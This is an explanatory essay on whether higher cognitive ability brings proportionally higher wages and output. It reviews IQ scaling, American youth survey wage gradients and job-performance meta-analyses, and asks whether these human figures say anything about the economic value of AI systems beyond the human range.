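# Returns to intelligence: what human wages show, and whether the pattern extends to AI systems above the human range

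## IQ scores, wages and the question of extrapolation

People who score higher on tests of cognitive ability earn modestly more on average. Economists and psychologists have long studied this difference for its bearing on schooling, hiring and inequality. It now also features in the debate over artificial intelligence (AI), because it is one of the few available measurements of what additional intelligence is worth. One side argues that if a much more intelligent person earns only somewhat more, a much more intelligent machine may also be worth only somewhat more, while the other side denies that this follows. They disagree about extrapolation, that is, whether a relation measured within the human range of intelligence can be extended beyond it.

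"Returns to intelligence" here means the extra output or value gained from more cognitive ability while other inputs stay the same. The economist Tyler Cowen (2023), in *Studies are showing that IQ doesn't guarantee wealth*, gave a typical summary of the human evidence. He cited a study in which people at the 75th percentile of IQ earned 10 to 16 per cent more than people at the 25th. Cowen drew a lesson for employers and did not mention machines. In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, the neuroscientist Kording and the labour economist Marinescu (2025) cite human earnings as part of their evidence that the returns to intelligence decrease, and they use that conclusion in a model of what AI adds to the economy.

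François Chollet, an AI researcher, made a similar argument in a 2017 essay. In a passage reprinted by Mind Matters (2018), he wrote that there is no evidence that a person with an IQ of 170 is more likely to have a great impact in their field than a person with an IQ of 130. Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, replied in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that differences among people set no limit on what machines can do without a further assumption, which Chollet had not stated.

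The argument predates both texts. In an online discussion of income and IQ in June, William Wiser (1997) doubted that IQ differences above a certain level meant anything. The economist Robin Hanson replied that, if so, the implications for AI were great. Wiser then explained that he had meant IQ test scores, which correlate with some forms of intelligence in some groups but are not the same thing as intelligence.

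### How an IQ score is built

A thorough IQ test contains about a dozen separate tests, from vocabulary to wooden block puzzles. People who do well on one tend to do well on the others, and cognitive ability is what the tests measure in common. The economist Garett Jones writes in *Hive Mind* that a single number can summarise 40 to 50 per cent of the differences between people on a modern test. The remaining differences are specific to individual tests, such as vocabulary or puzzles.

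Test makers turn raw results into IQ scores by giving the test to a large sample of people, ranking them, and fitting the ranks to a normal distribution, or bell curve, with an average of 100. They set the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how spread out the scores are, at 15 points. About two thirds of people score within one SD of the average, between 85 and 115. Someone who scores 130, two SDs above the average, scores higher than about 98 per cent of the population.

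An IQ score comes from a ranking, so it shows who is ahead of whom but not by how much. A scale of ranks has no zero and no ratios, so an IQ of 150 is not one and a half times an IQ of 100, and nobody can work out how much success would be proportionate to either score. Yet Kording and Marinescu write that people with higher IQs are not "proportionately" more successful, and Chollet likewise finds that exceptional intelligence brings no proportionally exceptional power.

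The ranking also has very few people at the top. On the normal curve, about 1 person in 740 scores above 145 and about 1 in 30,000 above 160, so a survey that follows 10,000 people would include thirteen or fourteen above 145 and probably none above 160. The tests are also less reliable at the top, and psychologists regard scores much above 160 as doubtful. Chollet writes in his essay that roughly 50,000 living people have an IQ of 170 or more. For a world of 7.5 billion, the normal curve gives about 12,000 with a standard deviation of 15 points, and nearly four times as many, about 46,000, with the standard deviation of 16 that some older tests used.

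### The wage gradient, and why it is not a correlation

Economists usually study pay through the log wage, the natural logarithm of the wage. Equal differences in log wages are equal proportional differences in pay: a rise from $10 to $20 an hour and a rise from $50 to $100 both add 0.69. The wage gradient is the average proportional rise in wages that goes with one more SD of cognitive ability. In a straight-line fit it follows from two other numbers:

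wage gradient = correlation between ability and log wages × SD of log wages

If ability and log wages have a correlation of 0.25, and log wages have an SD of 0.6, each additional SD of ability goes with an increase of 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 in log wages, or about 16 per cent more pay (e^0.15 ≈ 1.16). Cowen cites a pay difference of 10 to 16 per cent between the 25th and 75th percentiles of IQ. Those percentiles are 1.35 SDs apart, so the difference is roughly 7 to 12 per cent per SD.

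A low correlation between test scores and wages does not imply a small gradient. The correlation measures how closely people cluster around the fitted line, and the gradient measures how steep the line is. With a correlation of 0.25, people are so scattered around the line that the higher scorer of two people picked at random is the better paid only about 58 times in 100. If luck came to play a larger part in pay, so that the SD of log wages doubled to 1.2 while each SD of ability still raised wages by 16 per cent, the correlation would halve to 0.125 with no change in the gradient. Conversely, if pay depended on test scores alone but hardly varied, the correlation would be perfect and the gradient tiny.

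The choice of sample can have the same effect. *What Use Is Intelligence?*, by the psychologist Earl Hunt (2011), lists range restriction among the field's statistical problems. If researchers study a group whose scores are half as spread out as the population's, such as the staff of a selective firm, the correlation in the example drops from 0.25 to about 0.13, although each IQ point still goes with the same difference in wages.

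Some of the best-known evidence for low returns is evidence about scatter. Cowen reports that in Finland people at the 99th percentile of IQ reach, on average, only the 70th percentile of income. If both quantities follow a normal curve, a correlation of about 0.3 is enough to produce that result, however many euros separate the 70th percentile from the 50th. Under the heading of decreasing returns, Kording and Marinescu begin with the observation that the correlation between ability and earnings is "far from perfect". That is true, but decreasing returns are a matter of curvature: they mean that the line becomes flatter as ability rises. A loose scatter of points can surround a straight line, or one that grows steeper. (They also cite Swedish data on the highest earners, which have more to do with curvature.)

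### Whose returns

The word "returns" can refer to what the worker is paid, what the employer gains, or what society gains. Suppose an engineer redesigns a production line and saves her firm $200,000 a year, and the firm raises her salary by $20,000. Her own return is the raise, and the firm keeps the other $180,000 until competitors copy the design, prices fall and customers save several million. Wage surveys record the raise but not the spillovers, which are the value she creates that goes to others.

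Pay can also exceed the gain to society. A trader who is slightly faster than a rival may earn a fortune that consists mostly of the rival's losses. Private returns can therefore be higher or lower than social returns, and one has to check each case. The value of highly capable AI to an economy is the gain to society, whereas the wage gradient measures the gain to the worker.

### What the extrapolation assumes

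Estimating a machine's value from human wages requires assuming that wages track output, that the relation between ability and wages keeps the same shape at the top, that the scale of ability extends beyond the human range, and that AI differs from people only in ability. If any of these assumptions is false, the inference fails, but that does not show that the returns are high.

Standard theory supports the assumption that wages reflect output under certain conditions. Epoch AI, a research institute, uses the textbook model in which competition between employers drives a wage to the worker's marginal product, the extra output that one more unit of labour yields, because an employer who underpays loses the worker to another firm. The model leaves out spillovers, and real labour markets differ from it in other ways. Public employers often pay by grade, regardless of what the individual produces.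 Pleasant or prestigious work attracts more applicants and so pays less, and Cowen suggests that some of the cleverest people choose status or free time over money. Where such choices are common among high scorers, the rise in wages with IQ understates what their ability adds to output.

The shape of the relation between IQ and wages is hard to establish at the top because so few people score that high. If log wages have an SD of 0.6, the average for thirteen or fourteen people has a standard error of about 0.16, which is as large as the whole gradient in the example. The result therefore depends on the choice of curve. The table below starts from the same 16 per cent for the first SD and extends it in two ways, showing pay as a multiple of what an average scorer earns.

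| SDs above average | If each SD adds the same percentage | If each SD adds the same sum of money |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 2 | 1.35 | 1.32 |
| 3 | 1.57 | 1.49 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| 30 | 90 | 5.9 |

At two SDs the columns differ by less than the sampling error in a survey of 10,000 people. At thirty SDs they differ by a factor of fifteen, and the human data give no basis for choosing between them. The curve could also flatten out. The usual evidence for this is the average IQ of people at each level of earnings, but as the blogger persistentruminator points out in *IQ & Income*, that does not measure the effect of IQ on earnings. High ability might raise the odds of a very large income even if most people with very large incomes got them in other ways. The blogger still thinks a plateau in those averages points to diminishing returns, because a strong effect at the top would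 have raised them.

The table's last two rows also assume that "thirty SDs above average" is meaningful. IQ scores rank people against other people, and there is no population in which such a score would be a rank. The less specific idea that machines will be further along in the same direction is also open to challenge. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* criticises what it calls the linear model, which places all intelligent beings roughly on one line from less to more intelligent. If AI is strong where people are weak and weak where they are strong, a high IQ test score does not show that it has broad abilities.

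Yudkowsky accepts that there is a direction but denies that we can learn much about it from the human range. He argues that people share one brain design with small variations, and that not even Einstein had a brain a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster than the average. The cleverest chimpanzees build no rockets, but it would have been a mistake to infer from this that no human could reach the Moon. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) considers a related explanation, that people differ in ability mainly because some carry more harmful mutations than others. If so, the spread among people would reveal little about how hard it is to improve on a human mind. According to the essay, this explanation is incomplete because it doesn't account for why the distance from a mouse to an average person looks so much greater than the distance from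 an average person to Einstein.

Yudkowsky also argues that the career of the mathematician John von Neumann is weak evidence about whether an enormously larger and faster mind could transform the economy. Von Neumann had an ordinary-sized brain, and his career might have been much the same whether or not such a mind could do this. The argument seems right for gains that appear only with very different hardware. It has less force against Chollet's narrower point that if returns rose steeply all the way up, some of the rise ought to be visible among people. Chollet would also reject the comparison with chimpanzees. He writes that a clever human raised in the jungle is "but a hairless ape", and in his view the comparison credits the individual brain with what civilisation has accumulated.

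Finally, wages are the price of a person's time, and a person has only one body, one working day and one set of memories. Writing on his blog Noahpinion in 2026, the economist Noah Smith accepted that individual intelligence may well have diminishing returns but still expected large productivity gains from AI. Firms can run more copies of an AI by building more data centres, and the copies work fast and can absorb more data than any team of people could pass among themselves. These advantages don't require AI to be cleverer than a person, so it could be very valuable even if wages did not rise with IQ at all. Smith reports Chollet's answer that people already get most of these advantages through external tools, and replies that groups of people are still limited by what one person can grasp and explain to another.

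Other differences may lower the value of AI. Human workers supply physical labor as well as intelligence, and Kording argues in *Intelligence saturation* that added intelligence helps less and less while physical inputs stay fixed. Cowen expressed a broader doubt on the Dwarkesh Podcast, where he said he finds it hard to see any simple lever, "intelligence or not", that would produce breakaway economic growth. Neither argument depends on the wage gradient, and a steep gradient would not refute them.

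## The American youth surveys: how large the wage gradient is

Much of what economists know about the wage gradient in the United States comes from the two National Longitudinal Surveys of Youth, run by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The surveys follow young people into working life and record their schooling, jobs and pay. The first began interviews in 1979 with 12,686 people born between 1957 and 1964. The second follows 8,984 people who were 12 to 16 years old in 1997. Members of both groups took a test of cognitive ability when they were young, so researchers can compare each person's score with their earnings years later.

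Heckman, Stixrud and Urzua, in *The Effects of Cognitive and Noncognitive Abilities on Labor Market Outcomes*, describe the three parts of the 1979 group: a random sample of 6,111 civilians, 5,295 additional Hispanic, black and poor white youths, and 1,280 members of the armed forces. Because the full group is not a plain cross-section of young Americans, researchers have to decide which parts to use and how to weight them. Their estimates differ partly because they make different choices.

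### The test and its ceiling

In the summer of 1980 more than 90 per cent of the first group sat the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery, a set of ten tests that the US military uses to screen recruits and assign them to jobs. Four of the ten make up the Armed Forces Qualification Test (AFQT): word knowledge, paragraph comprehension, arithmetic reasoning and a second mathematical test that varies with the scoring version. The second group took the battery on a computer, at ages 12 to 17. Researchers usually rescale the AFQT to an average of zero and an SD of one, so one SD corresponds to 15 IQ points.

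The AFQT score partly reflects what people have learned at school. Neal and Johnson (1996), in *The Role of Premarket Factors in Black-White Wage Differences*, estimated how much a year of schooling raises it. Abler pupils tend to stay in school longer, so the study used differences in schooling that came from birth dates. Most school districts admit children by a cut-off date, and a child born in the last quarter of a year often starts school a year later than one born earlier that year. The later starters have completed less school by the time of the test, for a reason that has little to do with ability. From these differences, Neal and Johnson calculated that a year of school raises the score by 0.22 SDs for men and 0.25 for women, or between three and four IQ points. Herrnstein and Murray, who treated the AFQT as a measure of inherent ability in *The Bell Curve*, had estimated the effect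 at 0.07 SDs.

The test also has a low ceiling. Neal and Johnson report unadjusted scores from 95 to 258, with an average of 196.5 and an SD of 36.65 in the random part of the sample. The lowest score is 2.8 SDs below the average, but the highest is only 1.7 above it, equivalent to an IQ of about 125. On a normal curve, nearly 5 per cent of people are above that point, and the AFQT can't measure how far above it they are. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the surveys about the pay of exceptionally able people, however large the samples are.

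### About a fifth more pay for each SD

Neal and Johnson wanted to know how much of the wage gap between black and white workers was already present, as a gap in skills, before people started work. The wage gradient was a by-product. They restricted the sample to people born after 1961, who were 18 or younger when tested and had not yet completed a year of college. They then took the hourly wages of 1,593 men and 1,446 women in 1990 and 1991, at ages 26 to 29. For men the fitted equation was:

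log wage = 0.172 × score − 0.013 × score² + terms for age and ethnic group

Near the average score, each additional SD was associated with 19 per cent higher pay for men (0.172 in log wages) and 26 per cent higher pay for women (0.228). These estimates control only for age and ethnic group, so they include whatever high scorers gained by staying longer in education or entering better-paid occupations.

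The squared term allows the line to bend. For men the coefficient is −0.013, so the line flattens slightly, and at 1.5 SDs above average another SD goes with about 14 per cent more pay. For women the coefficient is +0.013 and the line steepens. Neither bend is statistically distinguishable from a straight line. But the standard error for men is 0.011, and this uncertainty alone means the gradient at 1.5 SDs could be anywhere from 7 to 22 per cent. A sample of 3,000 people is therefore too small to show whether returns are decreasing, even at a level of ability that about one person in fifteen exceeds.

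Such calculations leave out people without a job because they have no wage. Neal and Johnson returned 81 men who were not working to the sample, assuming that any wage they could have got was below the median for men of similar skill. The gradient in median wages was then 0.206, or 23 per cent. If low scorers are more often out of work, figures for workers alone somewhat understate what ability is worth to the person who has it.

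Zagorsky (2007), in *Do you have to be smart to be rich?*, looked at the same generation in 2004, when its members were in or approaching their forties. He found that each IQ point was associated with $234 to $616 more income a year, holding various other factors constant. (Scientific American gave the lower figure as $202.) For 15 points, that is about $3,500 to $9,200, or 9 to 23 per cent of a $40,000 income. Annual income is a looser measure than the hourly wage because it also depends on hours worked.

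Zagorsky's study is better known for its other result, that IQ had no statistically distinguishable relationship to wealth. In *You don't have to be smart to be rich, study finds* (2007), a press report on the work, he said that being very smart does not protect people from financial difficulty. The wealth result has little bearing on returns to intelligence as this debate uses the term, because wealth depends on saving, inheritance, divorce and house prices as well as on earnings. Two people who contribute the same amount at work can retire with very different fortunes.

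The surveys agree reasonably well with the wider literature. A textbook figure, Macmillan's *Smart and rich?*, gives a correlation of 0.30 between test score and income among Zagorsky's 7,403 people. RIOT IQ's *Does High IQ Actually Correlate With Higher Salary After Age 30?* (July 2026), a page from a provider of online intelligence tests, reports a correlation of 0.23 from the sociologist Tarmo Strenze's 2007 meta-analysis of studies that followed people over time. The page still relies on Strenze and Zagorsky for its figures. If log income has an SD of 0.6, as in the earlier example, the two correlations correspond to about 20 and 15 per cent more income per SD of test score, though this conversion is rough because the spread of incomes varies between samples.

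### Comparing people with the same schooling

The gradient shrinks when researchers compare people who have had the same amount of education. Among the white men in Neal and Johnson's sample it falls from 20 to 13 per cent once the regression includes the highest grade completed, and among the black men from 23 to 13. The size of the drop follows from how much schooling high scorers get and what it pays:

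gradient without schooling = gradient with schooling + (extra years per SD × return to a year)

For white men, the two gradients are 0.183 and 0.125 in log wages, and each year of school is associated with an increase of 0.035. The difference of 0.058 between the gradients implies that each additional SD of ability was associated with about 1.7 more years of school.

Neal and Johnson prefer the estimate that does not control for schooling. A teenager who scores well, goes to college and earns more as a result has gained from ability, and comparing that teenager only with other graduates removes the gain. The smaller estimate, which controls for schooling, is closer to the returns to intelligence as defined here, with other inputs held fixed, because years of study are a costly input. But it removes too much if abler students learn more from each year in college, because part of the apparent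 return to a year of college is then a return to ability.

Regression can only partly separate the effects of ability and schooling on wages. Heckman and Vytlacil (2001), in *Identifying the Role of Cognitive Ability*, point out that the two are so closely linked that, over a wide range, researchers cannot vary one independently of the other. Few people with very high scores leave school early, and few with very low scores finish college. A regression fills in the missing combinations by assuming a particular form for the relation, so the estimate depends partly on that assumption.

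The same link distorts estimates of what education is worth, a problem that economists call ability bias. *The Changing Roles of Education and Ability in Wage Determination* (Castex and Dechter, 2014) measures this bias using the 1979 survey. Young men with a bachelor's degree earned 69 per cent more than men who had not finished high school. Among men with equal AFQT scores, the difference was 47 per cent.

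Castex and Dechter estimated the gradient separately at each level of education. In the 1979 group, it was 9 per cent per SD for men who had stopped at a high school diploma and 17 per cent for men with a bachelor's degree. For women, the figures were 11 and 18 per cent. This is some evidence against decreasing returns, because the payoff to ability was larger in the group with higher ability. It could equally mean that ability and education each raise the payoff to the other. In the 1997 group, the difference between education levels had almost disappeared.

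Occupation also explains some of the gradient. According to *More than general intelligence*, differences between occupations account for more than 20 per cent of the variation in IQ. RIOT IQ concludes that IQ raises pay mainly by sorting people into higher-status occupations and more education, and hardly at all within a given role. Castex and Dechter's figures support the claim about education better than the claim about occupations. With education and family background held constant, adding occupation and industry lowered the coefficient for men in the 1979 group only from 0.068 to 0.061, and for women from 0.095 to 0.074. Most of the remaining gradient therefore lay within occupational categories, though these are broad and may hide further sorting.

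### Noisy scores and employers who learn

Test scores measure ability with some error, because people may sleep badly before the test or guess well. These errors make the estimated wage gradient too small, since some people with high scores were only lucky and earn average wages. If chance accounts for 10 per cent of the variance in scores, the estimate is about 10 per cent too small. The bias is larger when the regression includes schooling, which accounts for some of the real differences in ability but none of the error. With a correlation of 0.55 between score and schooling, about what Castex and Dechter find, the same amount of error makes the estimate about 14 per cent too small.

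A second test can correct for this, since bad luck on one day should not recur on another. Castex and Dechter took survey members who had also sat the SAT, a college admissions test, and used only the part of the AFQT score that the SAT could predict. In the 1979 group, with schooling held constant, the gradient rose from 17 to 24 per cent for men and from 8 to 21 per cent for women. The correction is probably too large. It assumes that the SAT is related to wages only through the ability that the AFQT measures, but colleges use the SAT to choose students, and attending a better college may itself raise pay. The estimates also cover only people who finished high school and took the SAT.

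Age matters because employers do not see the AFQT score. They set starting pay by what they expect of people with a given diploma. As they watch someone work, they learn more about that person's productivity, and pay moves towards it. Altonji and Pierret (2001) developed this account of employer learning. If it is right, wages should depend more on the score and less on schooling as workers gain experience. Castex and Dechter find that pattern in the wages of the 1980s. The return to ability may therefore be highest at older ages than the main estimates cover, since almost everyone in them was under 30, and the gradient over a whole career could be larger.

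The same pattern may also arise because abler workers learn faster on the job, so their productivity advantage grows over time. Under employer learning, early-career wages understate a difference in output that already exists. If abler workers learn faster, that difference is smaller at first, and early wages may reflect it accurately. Wage records alone can hardly distinguish the two explanations, because under both, the score matters more to wages as people gain experience.

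### A smaller gradient in the 2000s

Castex and Dechter's main finding is that the gradient fell between the two surveys. They compared the wages of roughly 9,900 people from the 1979 group, measured from 1980 to 1991, with those of 5,900 people from the 1997 group, measured from 1999 to 2008. Everyone in the comparison was aged 18 to 28 and had finished their education. The table gives the percentage rise in hourly pay for each SD of AFQT score, with qualifications, work experience, race and local conditions held constant.

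| People compared | Men, 1979 group | Men, 1997 group | Women, 1979 group | Women, 1997 group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | 3 | 11 | 6 |
| Tested at age 16 | 9 | 3 | 14 | 5 |
| SAT takers, before correction for noise | 17 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| SAT takers, after correction for noise | 24 | 10 | 21 | 6 |

The paper's introduction puts the decline at 30 to 50 per cent, which understates the result for men. In the first row, the decline is about 66 per cent for men and 42 per cent for women. When Castex and Dechter measured education in years instead of qualifications, the decline was about 60 per cent for men but only 23 per cent for women.

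One possible explanation is that the later group took the test less seriously. Its members were paid $75 for taking part, compared with the equivalent of $97 for the earlier group, and careless answers are a poor measure of ability. The 1997 survey recorded why people took the test, so Castex and Dechter could compare men who were curious or thought the study important with men who wanted the money, had nothing else to do or came because a relative wanted them to. The gradient was nearly 5 per cent for the first set and less than 2 per cent for the second. Effort evidently matters, but even the first set had a gradient only half as large as that of the 1979 group. Differences in age, family background and industry mix did not account for the fall either.

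Castex and Dechter attribute the fall in the return to the test score to slower technological growth, which their own index shows from the late 1990s. They rely on the Nelson-Phelps hypothesis that skill is most valuable when workers have to adapt to change. Their alternative explanation is that schools and colleges became better at selecting on merit, so that a degree revealed more about a person's ability and the test score added less. On that view, employers still paid for ability, but through the degree. The data fit this at least in part, since the return to a bachelor's degree rose as the return to the score fell.

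The score had a similar effect on starting pay in both groups, but the effect grew less over later years of work in the 2000s. The oldest members of the 1997 group were 28 in the last year of wages that Castex and Dechter used, so their results cannot show whether the gradient recovered at 35 or 45.

Earlier evidence on whether the gradient has changed is mixed. Castex and Dechter cite work by Murnane, Willett and Levy on men aged 24 in 1978 and 1986, which attributed 38 per cent of the rise in the return to education to a rising return to mathematical skill. But Neal and Johnson note that a study of men drafted during the Korean War found a relation between AFQT scores and 1964 earnings roughly similar to the one they found for white men a quarter of a century later. The gradient may have been fairly stable over the long run, with a high point around the computerisation of the 1980s, but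 three or four snapshots, taken with different tests at different ages, are not enough to establish this.

The wage gradient also varies between countries. In *Do Cognitive Test Scores Explain Higher US Wage Inequality?*, Blau and Kahn (2001) used an international survey of adult literacy from 1994 to 1996. They found that American wages were more unequal than wages elsewhere partly because test scores varied more in the United States, and partly because the labour market there paid more for a given difference in skill. The gradient depends on institutions, technology and the supply of able people, so anyone who extends it to machines has to choose which country and decade to take it from.

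### Other traits and the causal share

Most of the variation in pay is unrelated to test scores. In Neal and Johnson's sample of men, age and ethnic group account for 6 per cent of the variance in log wages, and adding the AFQT score brings this to 17 per cent. In *Cognitive Ability, Wages, and Meritocracy*, Cawley, Conneely and colleagues conclude that measured cognitive ability is only a minor predictor of social performance. They find that ability matters more for white-collar wages than for blue-collar ones, which depend on many non-cognitive factors. David Deming compared the two youth surveys in a 2017 paper and found that the return to social skills had risen between them.

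Other influences on wages, like luck, add scatter without changing the gradient, unless they are correlated with test scores. If patient people earn more and also score higher on the AFQT, the measured gradient includes some of the effect of patience. Patience and scores could easily be correlated, because patience helps pupils learn what the test covers.

How to deal with such hidden traits was part of the controversy over *The Bell Curve*. Herrnstein and Murray compared people at a single point in time, while Cawley, Heckman and Vytlacil followed the same people over several years with a method known as random effects. *Revisiting The Bell Curve Debate Regarding the Effects of Cognitive Ability* rejects both approaches for the survey data. Random effects gives the right answer only if a person's permanent unmeasured traits are unrelated to the score. The usual remedy, looking only at changes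 within each person's career, can't estimate the effect of the score because the score never changes. The paper proposes the Hausman-Taylor estimator, which isolates that effect by using variables that change over time and that the analyst is willing to assume are unrelated to the hidden traits. This assumption may be easier to defend than the one random effects requires.

Family background is the most obvious common cause, since well-off and educated parents can help their children both score well and find good jobs. Castex and Dechter held parents' education, family income and family structure constant in a smaller sample that had this information. The gradient in the 1979 group was then 7 per cent for men and 10 per cent for women, compared with 10 and 11 per cent in the full sample. These controls probably overcorrect somewhat, because able parents tend to have both higher incomes and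 able children.

Among Americans born around 1960, one more SD of cognitive ability went with 15 to 25 per cent more pay by early middle age, and with roughly 10 to 15 per cent more among people of equal schooling. Among those born in the early 1980s, the difference at equal schooling was 3 to 6 per cent before the age of 29. The study Cowen cited implies a difference of 7 to 12 per cent per SD, which is within the range of these estimates. None of the figures comes from an experiment. Family advantages and unmeasured traits push them up, noise in the scores pushes them down, and the sizes of these errors are too uncertain to assume that they cancel. For the older group, most of the estimates are consistent with a causal effect of about 10 per cent per SD on a worker's own pay, with schooling held constant. For the effect to be zero, hidden traits would have to explain why the relation persists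 among people with the same level of education, in the same occupation or from similar families.

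## Job performance studies: whether pay tracks what workers produce

The youth surveys record what employers paid, but an employer may pay two people the same even if one gets far more done. Industrial psychologists have studied the work itself since the early twentieth century, mainly to help firms decide whom to hire. They give people a test of cognitive ability, measure how well they do their jobs, and calculate the correlation between the two, which they call the test's validity coefficient. A coefficient of 0 would make the test useless for predicting performance, while a coefficient of 1 would let an employer rank workers' performance perfectly by their scores.

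These studies usually measure performance by supervisors' ratings. Some researchers use production or sales records instead, and military psychologists have often used hands-on tests, in which an examiner watches people do tasks from their own jobs.

### How the central estimate fell from 0.51 to 0.31

For two decades, the standard estimate of the correlation between cognitive ability and job performance was 0.51. Schmidt and Hunter reported it in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (1998), a review of 85 years of research. The figure came from US Employment Service studies that used the General Aptitude Test Battery and covered more than 32,000 employees in 515 jobs. It applies to jobs of medium complexity, which make up over 60 per cent of jobs in the United States.

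*Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports that the average correlation in the raw data was only 0.28, and that the psychologist John Hunter raised it to 0.51 in two steps.

Hunter first corrected for unreliable ratings. Supervisors who rate the same worker often disagree, and this noise weakens the correlation between ratings and test scores. He assumed a reliability of 0.60, roughly the correlation between two supervisors' ratings of the same people. Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the reliability gives 0.28 / √0.60 = 0.36.

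The second step allowed for range restriction, which lowers the correlation among the staff of a selective firm. An employer wants to know how well a test predicts performance among applicants, but researchers can only measure the performance of people who got the job. The standard correction is:

corrected validity = U × r / √(1 + (U² − 1) × r²)

Here r is the coefficient after the first step, and U is the SD of scores among applicants divided by the SD among employees. Hunter had no data on applicants, so he pooled the employees from all the jobs and used the SD of their scores as an estimate of the SD among applicants to each job. This gave a U of 1.5, which raises the coefficient from 0.36 to about 0.5.

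Sackett and colleagues argue that a U of 1.5 is far too large for these studies. About 80 per cent of them tested people who already had the job, and in the rest the employer never saw the scores. The firms must therefore have hired on some other basis, such as an interview. Hiring by interview narrows the spread of test scores only to the extent that interview results and test scores go together. If the SD among applicants is 1, then:

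SD of test scores among those hired = √(1 − c² × (1 − s²))

In this formula, c is the correlation between the test and the hiring method, and s is the SD that remains on the hiring method after selection. If a firm hires the top half of its applicants, s is about 0.6. If it hires on the test alone, c is 1, the SD of test scores also drops to 0.6, and U is 1.67. If it hires on an interview that correlates 0.5 with the test, the SD of test scores drops only to 0.92, and U is 1.09. A correlation of 0.5 is about the highest that Sackett and colleagues found between different kinds of hiring method. Even with a correlation of 0.8, firms would have had to reject about 95% of applicants to produce Hunter's figure. In a later set of 264 studies with the same test battery, U was 1.06.

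Other researchers had inferred U from hiring rates by assuming that employers selected on the test score alone. Sackett and colleagues describe a check of this method using SAT scores at 174 colleges. The colleges admitted 62 per cent of applicants on average, which would imply a U of 1.54, but the actual figure was 1.2.

Sackett and colleagues therefore kept the correction for unreliable ratings and dropped the one for range restriction. They also included jobs at every level of complexity and added European and British studies. Their revised estimate is 0.31. Correcting for the most range restriction they consider plausible would raise it only to between 0.34 and 0.36.

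All of those data come from the twentieth century. Sackett, Demeke and colleagues (2023), in *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability*, combined 153 samples from this century, covering 40,740 people, and found an average observed correlation of 0.16, or 0.22 after correction. The correlation has fallen, as the wage gradient did between the two American youth surveys, though changes in the mix of jobs or in how supervisors rate people could also have caused the drop.

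### The defence of the higher figure

Several psychologists objected when Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, applied the revised estimates to how firms should hire. Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, point out that a lack of data on applicants does not show that range restriction was absent. They cite older reviews that found similar observed validities in studies of current employees and studies of applicants, and infer that range restriction affected both to a similar degree. This inference is weak, because the validities would also be similar if neither kind of study had much range restriction. Their practical proposal is more persuasive. They would take the spread of scores among job applicants nationally and reduce it by about 10 per cent, because people who apply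 for the same job are somewhat more alike than applicants in general.

Cucina and Hayes, in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, defend Hunter's choice of comparison group. State employment offices used the test battery to guide unemployed people towards suitable work, so the relevant "applicants" were close to the whole American workforce. This defence is stronger for estimating returns to intelligence than for hiring, because the wage gradient is measured per population SD and the performance figure should be too. If the SD of scores among applicants for a single job is 10 per cent smaller than in the workforce, a coefficient of 0.31 becomes roughly 0.34 per population SD. Hunter's figure would imply a much larger adjustment, but Cucina and Hayes acknowledge that nobody has a solid explanation for his figure. Most of the jobs were entry-level, and only 4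 per cent of the studies covered jobs that required a degree.

Cucina and Hayes also object to supervisors' ratings as a measure of performance. The correction for unreliability removes random disagreement between supervisors, but not biases they share, such as a preference for agreeable people. From older data on about 3,300 workers, Cucina and Hayes calculate a validity of 0.49 against hands-on tests. In a similar number of workers, the validity against ratings was 0.27. Neither figure is corrected for range restriction. With that correction, they report a validity of 0.44 for the AFQT, the test used in the youth surveys, against hands-on tests in four branches of the US military.

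Sackett and colleagues reply that a hands-on test measures what people can do at their best, while an employer cares about what they do on an ordinary day. Cucina and Hayes doubt that this distinction matters much, since people who know a test is only for research may not try especially hard. It probably matters more than they think, because someone who repairs an engine faster than anyone else under observation may still spend much of the week on easier jobs. Hands-on tests probably overstate the correlation between ability and output, and ratings may understate it, so the true value could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.5. *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025) again defends the use of ability tests in hiring and admissions.

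### From a correlation to a difference in output

A validity coefficient alone does not show how much more an able worker produces. That also depends on how much output varies between workers. Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch (1990), in *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity*, found that this variation grows as the work becomes more complex. The standard deviation of output was about 19 per cent of the average in jobs of low complexity, 32 per cent in jobs of medium complexity and 48 per cent in the most complex jobs. It was considerably larger in sales. A professional at the 84th percentile of output therefore produces about 50 per cent more than an average colleague, while an unskilled worker at the same percentile produces about 20 per cent more.

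The conversion to output works in the same way as the one for wages:

extra output per SD of ability = validity × SD of output

With a validity of 0.3 and an output SD of 40 per cent, midway between the figures for skilled and professional work, each additional SD of ability goes with 12 per cent more output. The older validity of 0.51 gives 20 per cent. The table shows the results for each type of job as percentages of average output.

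| Type of job | SD of output | Validity 0.22 | Validity 0.31 | Validity 0.51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled and semi-skilled | 19 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Skilled | 32 | 7 | 10 | 16 |
| Managerial and professional | 48 | 11 | 15 | 24 |

The table probably understates the difference between simple and complex jobs, because it uses the same validity for every row. Schmidt and Hunter report validities of 0.23 for completely unskilled work and 0.58 for professional and managerial work. With those figures, an SD of ability is worth 4 per cent more output in the simplest jobs and 28 per cent more in the most complex. Both validities include Hunter's disputed correction, but removing it would lower them by similar proportions, so most of the contrast would remain.

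These calculations take their validities mostly from studies that used ratings and their SDs from studies that counted output. The product is right only if ability is as closely related to output as it is to ratings. The calculations also assume that output rises linearly with ability, so they can't show whether returns flatten among the most able workers.

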